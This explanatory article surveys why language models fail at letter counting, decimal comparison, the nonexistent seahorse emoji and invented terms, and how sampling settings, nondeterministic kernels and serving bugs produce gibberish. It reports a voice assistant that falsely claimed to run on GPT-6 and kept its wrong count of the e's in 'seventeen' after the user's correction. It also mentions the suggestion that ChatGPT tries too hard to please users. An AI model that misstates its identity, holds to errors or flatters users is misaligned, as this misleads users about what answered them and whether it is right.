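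Something similar seems to happen with single letters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) examined three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, fed in one character at a time. The models handled this unfamiliar input by recovering the words internally. This helps them answer questions about the world, but it would hinder anyone who spaces out a word's letters so that the model will count them.

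But the merging doesn't necessarily destroy the letter count. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", taking the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and most models scored close to that. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

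Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the count from the models' internal vectors, and tested them on unseen words. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model's own answer was wrong. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The researchers also used the logit lens to track the probabilities from layer to layer when the model failed. In Qwen2.5-3B, parts of the last two layers together widened the gap between the wrong answer and the right one by about 21 percentage points.

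On this account, the model represents the correct count internally but fails to output it. The probes are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because long words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could do fairly well from word length alone. The study also lacked the usual control tasks for measuring what a probe learns by itself. The logit-lens result does show that the late layers favour a default answer, at least in small models that have to reply in a single token.

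### What the benchmarks measure

If tokenisation were the main cause, accuracy should depend on how the tokeniser splits a word. To test this, Uzan and Pinter drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a text collection and asked seven models to count letters or give a letter's position. The models had to reply with a number only. They averaged 77% on counting a given letter, with GPT-4o reaching 89%, but only 32% on finding the last occurrence of a letter.

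Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly a correct answer correlated with various properties of the question. A negative number means that accuracy fell as the property increased:

| Property | Counting a letter, average of all models | Counting a letter, GPT-4o | Finding the first occurrence, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | −0.307 | −0.340 | −0.170 |
| Length of the word | −0.209 | −0.099 | −0.136 |
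| Number of tokens in the word | −0.048 | 0.009 | 0.059 |
| Length of the token containing the letter | – | – | −0.245 |

Counting accuracy depended mostly on how many letters there were to count, and hardly on the number of tokens. The models tended to undercount. In questions about letter positions, long tokens hurt GPT-4o the most, as one would expect if a long token hides the order of its letters.

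The weak correlation with the number of tokens doesn't fully rule out the tokeniser as a cause. Every word in the benchmark reached the model as ordinary tokens, which hide the individual letters, so the results only compare different ways of hiding them and include no condition where the letters are visible.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on English words and on random strings of the same lengths. The random strings were less familiar but broke into smaller tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English. There was no significant difference in 172 of 197 comparisons, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the other 25. Familiarity should have made the English words easier, so this result supports the view that large tokens hinder the models.

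Larni and colleagues also asked models for the length of English words without letting them reason first. Accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. They attribute the decline to tokenisation, but words with more tokens are usually longer too, and they did not match the groups for length, so the cause is unclear. Tokenisation also hides every letter of a one-token word, yet the models got 43 of 44 such words right, probably because they had learned the lengths of common words in training. Errors on longer words were typically small. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave "undeclared" (unde / cl / ared) 11 letters instead of 10.

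Models also struggle to keep count over long stretches of text. Larni and colleagues gave models documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two character positions. With four worked examples in the prompt, the best model, gpt-oss-20b, extracted exactly the right text in 6.75% of cases, and no other model exceeded 0.5%. The task requires keeping a running total over thousands of characters that the model never receives separately. Models count better when they write the running count into their output, as in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*.

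These experiments point to at least two faults. Tokenisation forces the model to recall a word's spelling instead of reading it. The model then often miscounts the letters, and this second fault remains even when the letters are visible in the input.

### 9.11 and 9.9

Another well-known mistake is the answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A tokeniser that keeps short runs of digits together delivers the two numbers as

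9 / . / 11 and 9 / . / 9

The first two tokens match, and 11 is larger than 9, so a comparison token by token gives the wrong answer. To compare the numbers correctly, the model needs the number of digits in each last token. If the k digits after the point form the whole number n, they are worth n/10^k, so the 11 is worth 11/100 = 0.11 and the 9 is worth 9/10 = 0.9. The letters in "berry" pose a similar problem, because they too are inside a token.

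Tokenisers differ in how they split numbers. According to the LessWrong post, older models such as GPT-3 had single tokens for common numbers and split less common ones, so "1945" could be one token and "945" several. Newer tokenisers split numbers into groups of a fixed length, typically one digit for small models and three for large ones, and count the groups from the right so that units line up with units. This made whole-number arithmetic much easier. Digits after a decimal point, however, have to line up from the left. With groups of three counted from the right, .1234 becomes 1 / 234, and its first token no longer stands for a fixed decimal place.

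The main rival explanation is that the model has learned a different convention, in which 9.11 comes after 9.9. Software versions and manual sections are numbered this way, 11 September comes after 9 September, and such text is plentiful on the web. The model would then be applying this order when the user is asking about decimals.

Both explanations predict the wrong answer, but they differ in what should correct it. If the tokeniser causes the error, feeding in the same numbers one digit at a time should help, since 9 / . / 1 / 1 and 9 / . / 9 first differ at 1 against 9. If the convention causes it, the split should make little difference, but writing "9.11 metres" and "9.9 metres" should help, even though the tokens of the numbers stay the same. Both causes may well contribute, since training on text where 9.11 often follows 9.9 does little to teach a model that the token 11 is worth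 less than the token 9 in a decimal.

Writing out the steps avoids both problems. A model that first rewrites 9.9 as 9.90 compares 11 with 90, and one that subtracts gets 9.90 − 9.11 = 0.79, so 9.9 is larger. A code tool also works if the model picks the right comparison. Python treats 9.9 as the larger number, but a function for sorting software versions would rank 9.11 higher.

### What reasoning and code tools change

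Spelling a word out turns one hard step into many easy ones. Each letter becomes part of the text, so the model can mark each match and keep a written total. Xu and Ma found that every reasoning method they tried beat a direct answer, and with reasoning GPT-4o came close to 100% on their counting tasks. DeepSeek-R1 correctly counted the D's in DEEPSEEK in the same way. A commenter on the LessWrong post got the much older GPT-3.5 to count the r's in "strawberry" with explicit instructions.

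Many open-weight models of 2026 do well on short questions. Larni and colleagues tested the configurations with at least 27 billion parameters on four tasks: counting the letters in a word, checking whether it contains a given letter, checking whether it is a palindrome, and picking the longest of several strings. With four worked examples in the prompt, 25 of the 32 scores were at least 90%. The test did not include the leading hosted models, which are much stronger.

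Reasoning doesn't always help. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6 27B judged palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time without thinking and 88.6% with it, because after thinking it rejected more true palindromes. With no examples, however, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. Larni and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought can disturb a decision the model already makes well.

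Code is the more dependable remedy, since counting letters takes a single line of Python. In Xu and Ma's tests, coding models solved the counting tasks perfectly when asked for a program but failed when asked in plain language. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* points out that a user who has to request Python must already know the model would otherwise get the answer wrong. Whether the system reasons, runs code or passes the question to another model therefore matters as much as what it could do at its best.

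### "Seventeen" and the model behind the name

In September 2026, for example, ChatGPT miscounted the e's in "seventeen". In the clip that Landymore describes, the voice assistant told its user, a content creator known as Husk, that it was running on GPT-6, then spelled the word and gave a total of three. Husk pointed out that it had now spelled out four e's about five times. It replied "Alright", but when asked whether it agreed, it said the answer was still three.

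An OpenAI employee then explained that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, rather than GPT-6. GPT-Live-1 can "delegate" a question to a more powerful model but had not done so here. Husk asked why a user's objection didn't cause it to delegate, and the employee called this a "good point".

GPT-Live-1 had failed on the same word before. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker*, reports that Husk asked it the question on 8 July, the day of its release, and that it answered "two". The model was therefore still miscounting the word two months later, in a separate conversation, although it gave a different number. Both answers were too low, in line with the undercounting that Uzan and Pinter measured. Their models did worst on words like this one, which has four e's.

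The case reveals little about tokenisation. GPT-Live-1 listens and speaks at the same time, and OpenAI's public explanation didn't cover how the model represents spoken words. The model had also produced the letters one by one before it gave the total.

The clip also doesn't show what GPT-6 can do, because the assistant's claim to be GPT-6 was false. A product name such as ChatGPT can cover several models of very different strength, and the user may have no way to tell which one answered. Asking the assistant doesn't settle it, since the answer can be wrong. Anyone who wants to reproduce a failure needs to know the mode and how the question was routed as much as the wording.

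### Why a fix for one word may not reach the next

The strawberry question is now all over the internet, so a model can learn the answer "3" from its training text without getting better at counting. One commenter on the LessWrong post had the impression that this had happened to Claude, which did better on "strawberry" but not on similar questions about other words. Rabe and colleagues note that many models have improved on the original question, but recent ones still get small variations of it wrong. In terms of the lookup table, a memorised answer corrects the entry for one word but adds nothing to the entries for the tokens in "seventeen".

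Xu and Ma measured how far deliberate training carries over. They trained copies of Llama 3 on one counting task each, with worked reasoning in the training answers, and then tested every copy on all the tasks. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Extra training on | Counting a given letter | Length of the word | Number of different letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6 | 74.6 | 57.8 |
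| Counting a given letter | 70.4 | 64.4 | 35.0 |
| Length of the word | 28.2 | 74.2 | 22.8 |
| Number of different letters | 45.0 | 39.4 | 87.2 |

Training on letter counts doubled the model's score on that task but lowered its scores on the other two, although all three depend on how words are spelled. Training on word length didn't improve the score on word length. Most of the trained copies also scored somewhat lower on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

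## Questions with no true answer, such as the seahorse emoji

Some questions ask for something that doesn't exist, and the only correct reply is to say so. Unicode, the standard that gives every character and emoji a number, has emoji for a tropical fish, a dolphin, an octopus and a horse, but not for a seahorse. In September 2025, people noticed that several leading chatbots said there was a seahorse emoji and then repeatedly failed to print it.

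### What the chatbots printed

On 6 September 2025, a user of X posted a conversation in which ChatGPT, running GPT-5, couldn't settle whether a seahorse emoji exists. The post inspired SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, which tests other models. In one round, 360 calls used about 650 tokens each, although one sentence is enough to answer the question.

In *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*, Tangermann quotes a ChatGPT answer about the seahorse emoji that began with "Yes" and a tropical fish, went through ten more sea animals and suggested a horse. It then announced the official seahorse emoji but printed a unicorn, retracted it and offered a dragon. Another user's ChatGPT went through hundreds of emojis. Claude Sonnet 4 printed a unicorn and then a wave, correcting itself each time. It apologised for not displaying emojis reliably, but still maintained that the standard set contains a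 seahorse.

Other systems sometimes got it right. When Tangermann asked Google's AI Mode, a search feature built on the Gemini model, it answered that no such emoji exists and that many people falsely remember one. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports correct answers from Gemini and Meta AI. But independent researcher Theia Vogel's blog, vgel.me, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as models that had trouble. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* records a Gemini chatbot on a Discord server producing the line "I am a prison for emojis."

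Web search probably explains the difference. According to heise online, Gemini and Meta AI also had information about a blog post on the phenomenon, and the post was too recent to have been in their training data.

Artificial Analysis' *Seahorse* shows eight models' answers to "Show me a seahorse emoji". Three models answered that there isn't one, two offered to insert it if the user wanted, one presented a dolphin as the seahorse, and another presented a shark. The last model's answer went on for pages. Partway through, it stated that the real seahorse emoji doesn't exist and offered a crab instead, but then continued the search.

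### Vogel's explanation

Vogel published the best-known explanation, first on X and then in a longer post. It starts with how a model prints any emoji. To print a horse emoji, the model's layers must first build a vector that combines the meanings "horse" and "emoji". The unembedding turns this vector into a high score for the horse emoji, and the software prints it.

*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) summarizes Vogel's finding about the seahorse emoji. In the late layers, the model builds a vector that means "seahorse" plus "emoji", just as it would for a horse. No row of the unembedding matches this vector, but the unembedding still scores every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the closest row gets the highest score. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes a similar explanation by Brian Huang, in which the closest token is a fish.

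The fish is now part of the text that the model takes as input on the next step, and a fish after the words "the seahorse emoji is" is an obvious mistake. A likely continuation is a correction, such as "no, that's a fish", followed by a promise to give the right emoji. The text still implies that the seahorse emoji exists, and an emoji has to come next, so the layers build much the same vector again. The failed attempts in the text make the same fish less likely, so the model outputs a different emoji.

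"No matching token" is a slight simplification, because many existing emojis have no token of their own either. The model writes them as several tokens that each stand for one or more bytes. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, the horse face is F0 9F 90 B4 and the tropical fish is F0 9F 90 A0. Only the last byte differs, so the model can produce the first three before choosing the animal. A model whose tokeniser covers every byte can write any character, including emojis that Unicode added after its training, although Spicker claims it can't print those. It can't write a seahorse emoji because no sequence of bytes stands for one.

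### Reading the layers with the logit lens

Vogel's evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the vector from an earlier layer. The resulting scores show which tokens the model would favour if the calculation stopped at that layer. *The logit lens* explains that this is possible because each layer refines the same vector, so it always has the right length for the matrix.

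A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. *interpreting GPT* suggests, explicitly as speculation, that GPT converts its input into a guess about the next token almost at once and then refines that guess.

The readings can mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) points out that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers, so a matrix that suits the last layer may misread an earlier one. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, uses a small trained correction for each layer. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens to see where models switch between English and Japanese, and describes its readings as suggestive rather than causal evidence. The analysis also couldn't reliably distinguish Japanese from Chinese, because the two scripts share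 so many tokens. Emojis that share most of their bytes pose a similar problem.

The lens shows tokens related to seahorses and emojis in the late layers. This fits Vogel's explanation but doesn't prove that those components cause the fish to appear.

### A worked example

Suppose every vector has only three numbers. The first is positive for sea creatures and negative for everything else, the second does the same for horse-like things, and the third is positive for emojis and negative for words. The vocabulary has four tokens.

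If the user asks for a horse emoji, let the final vector be h = (−1, 2, 2). For a seahorse emoji, let it be h = (2, 1, 2). A token's score is the dot product of its row with h. For the fish emoji and the second request, this is

1 × 2 + (−1) × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3

The table gives all the scores, along with the probabilities at temperature 1:

| Token | Row | Score, horse request | Probability | Score, seahorse request | Probability |
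|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, −1, 1) | −1 | 0.2% | 3 | 77.6% |
| Horse emoji | (−1, 1, 1) | 5 | 97.7% | 1 | 10.5% |
| Pizza emoji | (−1, −1, 1) | 1 | 1.8% | −1 | 1.4% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, −1) | −1 | 0.2% | 1 | 10.5% |

A seahorse emoji would have the row (1, 1, 1) and a score of 5, the same as the horse gets when the user asks for a horse. It would appear 85% of the time. Without that row, the fish has the highest score, which is only 3.

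The softmax then hides how poor the match is, because the probabilities add up to one whether the best score is 5 or 3. Spicker argues that the model's final vector contains information about the quality of the match and that the last step discards it. But a developer couldn't simply treat a low top score as a warning, because scores in a real model also vary for many other reasons.

The example assumes that a model can combine meanings by adding vectors. There is some evidence for this, but actual results are less tidy than those in the table. In one test in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, arithmetic on a model's raw vectors gave the right word only about 30% of the time. The study suggests that some parts of the model carry a word's meaning, while others carry information about how it is written.

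### Two faults, not one

The spiral involves two separate faults. The model's weights favour a false "yes", and the model can't detect what it will print until the token is in the text.

People make the first mistake too. Users on Reddit and TikTok clearly remember a seahorse emoji, an example of the *Mandela effect*, in which many people share the same false memory. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations from Vogel. Models may have picked up the mistake from people's posts, or made the same reasonable guess as people did, since Unicode has so many other sea animals. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

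The list of emojis has a strong pattern, unlike the dissertation titles that Kalai and colleagues asked about, but the seahorse is an exception to it. Lists of emojis also rarely mention the ones that are missing, so ordinary training text does little to correct the guess that a seahorse emoji exists.

Three of the answers in Artificial Analysis' *Seahorse* show the first fault on its own. They give Unicode numbers for the seahorse that belong to the deer, the beaver and the dodo. A model can write any number, so the missing emoji doesn't explain these errors, which are ordinary hallucinations.

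Spicker argues that the seahorse emoji error is not a hallucination in the usual sense, because the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its output is limited, so more factual training wouldn't help. But "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji" is a false statement, and a model that had learned the truth would have no reason to build a vector for the emoji and no wrong output to correct. The systems that answered correctly suggest that a single retrieved sentence can be enough to prevent the error.

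Fixing either fault should stop the spiral. A reasoning model can try to print the emoji in its chain of thought, so that the wrong result appears before the answer begins. This helps only if the model then gives up, and reasoning models sometimes keep repeating the attempt instead.

### Testing the explanation

If Vogel is right, the same process should produce the right emoji when one exists, even in a model that fails on the seahorse. The longest answer in Artificial Analysis' *Seahorse* supports this. In the middle of its search, the model printed the emojis for a sea otter, a seal and a shrimp, and labelled them correctly.

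The wrong emojis should also be close to a seahorse in meaning, and the first attempts usually are: fish, horses, unicorns, dragons and dolphins. They should vary more between attempts than the answers to a request for a horse emoji, because no single token fits well. In the worked example, the top token has a probability of 77.6% instead of 97.7%. The published answers vary, but they are only weak evidence because they come from different models and prompts.

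The explanation fits the later stages of a spiral less well. The long answer later included a microbe, a circus tent and an owl, none of which resembles a seahorse. By then the text consisted mostly of failed attempts and jokes about them. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the history lead to more errors, and that effect may be more relevant here than the distance between vectors.

Tangermann instead suggests that ChatGPT won't admit the emoji doesn't exist because it tries so hard to please its users. This could contribute to the first "yes", particularly when the user asks to see the emoji. But the question "Is there a seahorse emoji?" doesn't show which answer the user wants, and trying to please users doesn't explain why the model prints a unicorn and immediately points out the mistake.

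Spicker compares the seahorse emoji to "ununderstandable", a rare but well-formed English word. According to a Reddit thread, some models denied that it was a word and others defined it wrongly. Vogel's explanation doesn't cover this case, because a model can easily write the word in pieces. If the reports are accurate, the more likely cause is the word's rarity in training text.

The logit lens requires a model's weights, and of the models Spicker says Vogel examined (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3), only Llama 3 has public weights. The explanation for ChatGPT and Claude is therefore inferred from similar behaviour. The explanation also needs a causal test, which researchers could run in an open model by removing the "sea" component from the late-layer vector. If the explanation is right, the model should then print a horse emoji far more often.

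The seahorse emoji is becoming a poor test. People have discussed it widely online since September 2025, so a newer model can learn this one answer, as happened with "strawberry". A fairer test would use a long list of plausible emojis that Unicode lacks and nobody talks about.

### Made-up terms and names

Jung and Gonen (2026) ran a large-scale test of this kind in *PHANTOMBENCH*, using invented terms and names instead of emojis. A program built the benchmark's 62,411 items from real ones.

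To make a technical term, the program splits real words and joins the parts. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule", which then replaces a word in a real term, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make a name, the program combines a common pattern with a more specific phrase from the same category. "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" become "Methods in Intelligent Human", an invented conference. The program then searches a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens for each item in four styles of capitalisation, and discards the item if it finds any match.

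Jung and Gonen asked models whether each item exists, what it means, and when and where it first appeared. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled a reply an abstention if, for example, it said the term was unknown or asked for more context. All other replies counted as hallucinations. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini's labels agreed with the human annotators' labels at least as well as the annotators' labels agreed with each other.

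Six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set. They abstained 84% of the time when the question was whether the item exists, but only 67% when it was what the item means. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7.3% of its replies overall and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%. More models answered questions about two smaller sets, one of terms and one of names. The figures are the percentage of replies that didn't abstain:

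| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 47.5 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 2.4 | 41.0 | 3.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 33.2 | 22.3 | 40.3 |
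| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 29.3 | 36.2 |

The wording of the question makes a large difference. GPT-OSS nearly always recognised that a name was invented when asked whether the thing existed, but gave a location for two thirds of the invented names when asked where the thing was. The second question assumes that the thing exists, as does "Show me a seahorse emoji".

Larger and specialised models did not always hallucinate less. The largest Qwen model did worse than the 14-billion-parameter one. A version of Mistral trained on legal text hallucinated on 89.7% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for the general version. But a medical version of Gemma had a rate of 47.2% on medical terms, down from 90.1% for the general version.

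The benchmark counts some reasonable answers as hallucinations. One of its invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so a model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole is interpreting it sensibly. An answer that makes up a date or place can't be justified this way. Abstaining isn't always a sign of good judgement, since the models that abstained most on invented items also tended to abstain more on real ones. When Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand, 11 contained false information about something related.

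The newest models in the study, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-OSS, date from 2025, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 behave. Jung and Gonen note that current chatbots often search the web first, which in many cases helps them abstain. They expect search to help less with rare terms, with languages other than English, and in hospitals or government offices, where privacy rules may forbid it. The rare terms matter most in practice. Across models and question types, abstention on invented items had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare real items, compared with 0.322 for common ones.

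An invented conference is also harder to spot than a fish emoji given in place of a seahorse. The model's vocabulary contains every word needed to describe "Methods in Intelligent Human", so a false description reads as smoothly as a true one, and nothing in the text prompts the model to correct itself.

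## Faults in the step that picks the next token

The seahorse emoji and the invented conferences show gaps in what models have learned. But a model that has learned everything it needs can still write nonsense if something goes wrong when software turns its scores into a token. The cause can be an unsuitable setting or a fault in software that the user never sees.

### How improbable tokens add up

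A real vocabulary holds far more absurd continuations than the single "cheese" in the example with four tokens. Suppose that one good token stands d = 20 logits above each of N = 100,000 bad ones. At temperature T, each bad token is e^(−d/T) times as probable as the good one, so the chance of drawing any of the bad ones is

P(bad) = N e^(−d/T) / (1 + N e^(−d/T))

At temperature 1, each of the 100,000 bad tokens has a probability of about two in a billion, and the chance of picking any one of them is 0.02%. That chance rises to 14% at temperature 1.5 and 82% at temperature 2. It also grows with the length of the answer. If p is the chance of a bad token at one step, an answer of 500 tokens contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^500, or about 10% at temperature 1.

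| Temperature | Bad token at one step | At least one in 500 tokens | One step, with top-p 0.99 | One step, with top-k 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 10% | 0 | 0.000008% |
| 1.2 | 0.57% | 94% | 0 | 0.0002% |
| 1.5 | 14% | nearly 100% | 13% | 0.006% |
| 2 | 82% | nearly 100% | 82% | 0.18% |

The chance climbs so steeply because temperature is in the exponent. Together, the bad tokens become as likely as the good one when N e^(−20/T) reaches 1, at a temperature of about 1.74. Real text is less uniform, because many steps have several acceptable tokens and the gap between good and bad tokens varies between steps. Temperatures below 1 remove nearly all of the tail but also make a model more likely to repeat itself.

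A slightly high temperature may have caused the gibberish reported in a support thread on wordpress.org. The user allanmartel was generating text with xAI's Grok 4.5 through a plugin. The text was normal for about four paragraphs and then turned into "olumbus consistentlystellungen ranks among the most buyer -friendly large Midwest marketset scaler", with scraps of Korean, Japanese, Thai and Hebrew further on. The plugin's author suspected the temperature, which was set to 1.2. The user put it back to 1 and reported the next day that the problem seemed to be gone.

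The user then asked how such a small change could matter. In the table, increasing the setting from 1 to 1.2 makes a bad token 28 times as likely at each step, and the first one appears after 174 tokens on average. A text can therefore start well and turn incoherent later, since every bad token becomes part of the input for the next step. One user's before-and-after comparison isn't strong evidence, but sampling very unlikely tokens from a multilingual vocabulary should produce this kind of mixture of scripts.

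### What top-k and top-p can't stop

The last two columns of the table are for software that applies the temperature before it filters. At temperature 1.2, the good token alone has 99.4% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.99 removes everything else. At 1.5 it has only 86%, and the filter keeps about 93,000 bad tokens to reach 99%.

The exact threshold matters too. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an account of faults in the company's Claude models, gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical values. At temperature 1.2, a threshold of 0.999 would leave about a 0.5% chance of a bad token at each step, which is hardly better than using no filter.

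Top-k does better in this example because it admits only 39 bad tokens, whatever the temperature. But at the start of a story, hundreds of first names might be acceptable, and a top-k of 40 would exclude most of them.

If the software skips the filters by mistake, it can again pick any token in the tail. Discarding the wrong tokens can do more damage than using no filter. In the example, if the software discards the one good token, only bad ones are left to choose from, even at temperature 0.

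The filters also depend on the scores they receive. Suppose a bad token's logit is 20 below the good one's, and a faulty calculation adds 21 to it. The bad token now leads by 1 and has a 73% chance of being picked at temperature 1. Top-k and top-p both keep it, and greedy decoding picks it every time. Lowering the temperature to get rid of this kind of gibberish makes the bad token more likely.

### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

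Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, even when nothing is broken. The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers as *floating-point* values, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and the result of a long sum then depends on the order of the additions. With three digits,

(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230, because 1234 rounds to 1230 both times

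1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240, because 1238 rounds to 1240

The calculations that produce a language model's answer normally contain no step whose order depends on which core of a graphics chip (GPU) finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, therefore rejects the common explanation that answers to the same prompt vary because a GPU's many cores work in parallel and may finish in any order. The company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time.

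The rounding can change with the size of the batch. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Its *inference kernels*, the small programs that do the model's calculations on the chip, divide the work according to how many requests there are. In a large batch, one core can add up all the terms for one request. In a small batch that would leave cores idle, so a kernel may split a sum among several cores and combine the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding.

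Thinking Machines showed the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The test was extreme, with intermediate totals of around a billion. In a language model the differences are usually far too small to matter, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher.

To see how often this happens, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Later near-ties between tokens split the answers further.

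The remedy is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Normalisation (which rescales the vectors), matrix multiplication and attention need such kernels because they involve long sums. Attention is the hardest, because its sums grow with the length of the text and the kernel has to split them to use the whole chip. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 entries into four parts of 250 one time and a different number of parts another time. The new kernel fixes the size of the parts, so it always divides 1,000 entries into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were the same.

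The new kernels are slower. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 after an improvement to attention. Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimising them, so later versions could well be faster.

*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) gives the same explanation for the serving program SGLang and adds a second source of variation, the cache in which SGLang stores earlier results for reuse. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) reduces the rounding error instead of keeping the order of additions fixed. Its method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32. Rounding should then flip far fewer near-ties, though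 a different order of additions could still flip a few.

Small rounding differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, the serving software runs the model to generate answers, and the training software then adjusts the model's weights according to how the answers scored. The two programs round differently, so the model that generates the answers differs slightly from the one being trained. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for this mismatch. When both programs produced identical numbers, training was stable without a correction.

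"Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both right, so this kind of variation isn't itself a failure, but it makes real faults harder to diagnose. Even at temperature 0, a prompt that failed once may work on the next attempt without the user changing anything, because the number of other people's requests has changed. The content of those requests has no effect.

### ChatGPT, February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer ordinary questions with gibberish. One reply quoted by 404 Media included "the work of service and any medical today to the field of data" and then "the pool to the land to the top of the seam". Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) describes another reply, in which ChatGPT asked whether it would "glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type" and then drifted into something like Spanish.

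OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the incident's entry on the company's status page, records that OpenAI announced an investigation at 11:40 p.m., reported seven minutes later that it had identified the problem, and declared ChatGPT back to normal about seven and a half hours after the first notice. When Popular Science asked what had caused the outputs, the company referred the magazine to the status page.

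OpenAI published its explanation about 18 hours after the all-clear. It said an "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The model "chose slightly wrong numbers" or, in more technical terms, the inference kernels "produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations".

The phrase "slightly wrong numbers" is puzzling if taken literally. Tokens are numbered with little regard to meaning, so a token one number away from the intended one is usually unrelated to it. If the software had picked neighbouring numbers, the output should have been a jumble of word fragments and scripts, like the text from the WordPress thread. The published samples are mostly English words, with passable grammar over short stretches. Slightly wrong logits fit these samples better, since they would allow words that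 suit the last few words but not the question, though this is only a guess from a few screenshots.

OpenAI's account has too little detail for an outside engineer to reproduce the bug and test the explanation. OpenAI didn't name the optimisation, the kernel or the GPU configurations, or say what share of answers was affected or why its own checks missed the bug. It did say that the fault lay in the serving software, and the speed of the repair supports this, because the company could hardly have retrained a model overnight.

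### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic published much more about a set of faults that made Claude worse for several weeks in the summer of 2025. The company runs its models on three kinds of chip: Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. It offers them through its own service and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Three bugs overlapped:

| Fault | When | Models | Published extent |
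|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Unsuitable tokens got a high probability | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | None |
| Top-k lost the best token | From 25 or 26 August; last dated rollback 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4 | None |

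The misrouting was a fault in how requests were assigned to servers, not in how tokens were picked. Anthropic was preparing servers for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, and some short requests to Sonnet 4 ended up there. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spreads requests among its servers misrouted many more. The misrouted share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On Bedrock the share never exceeded 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

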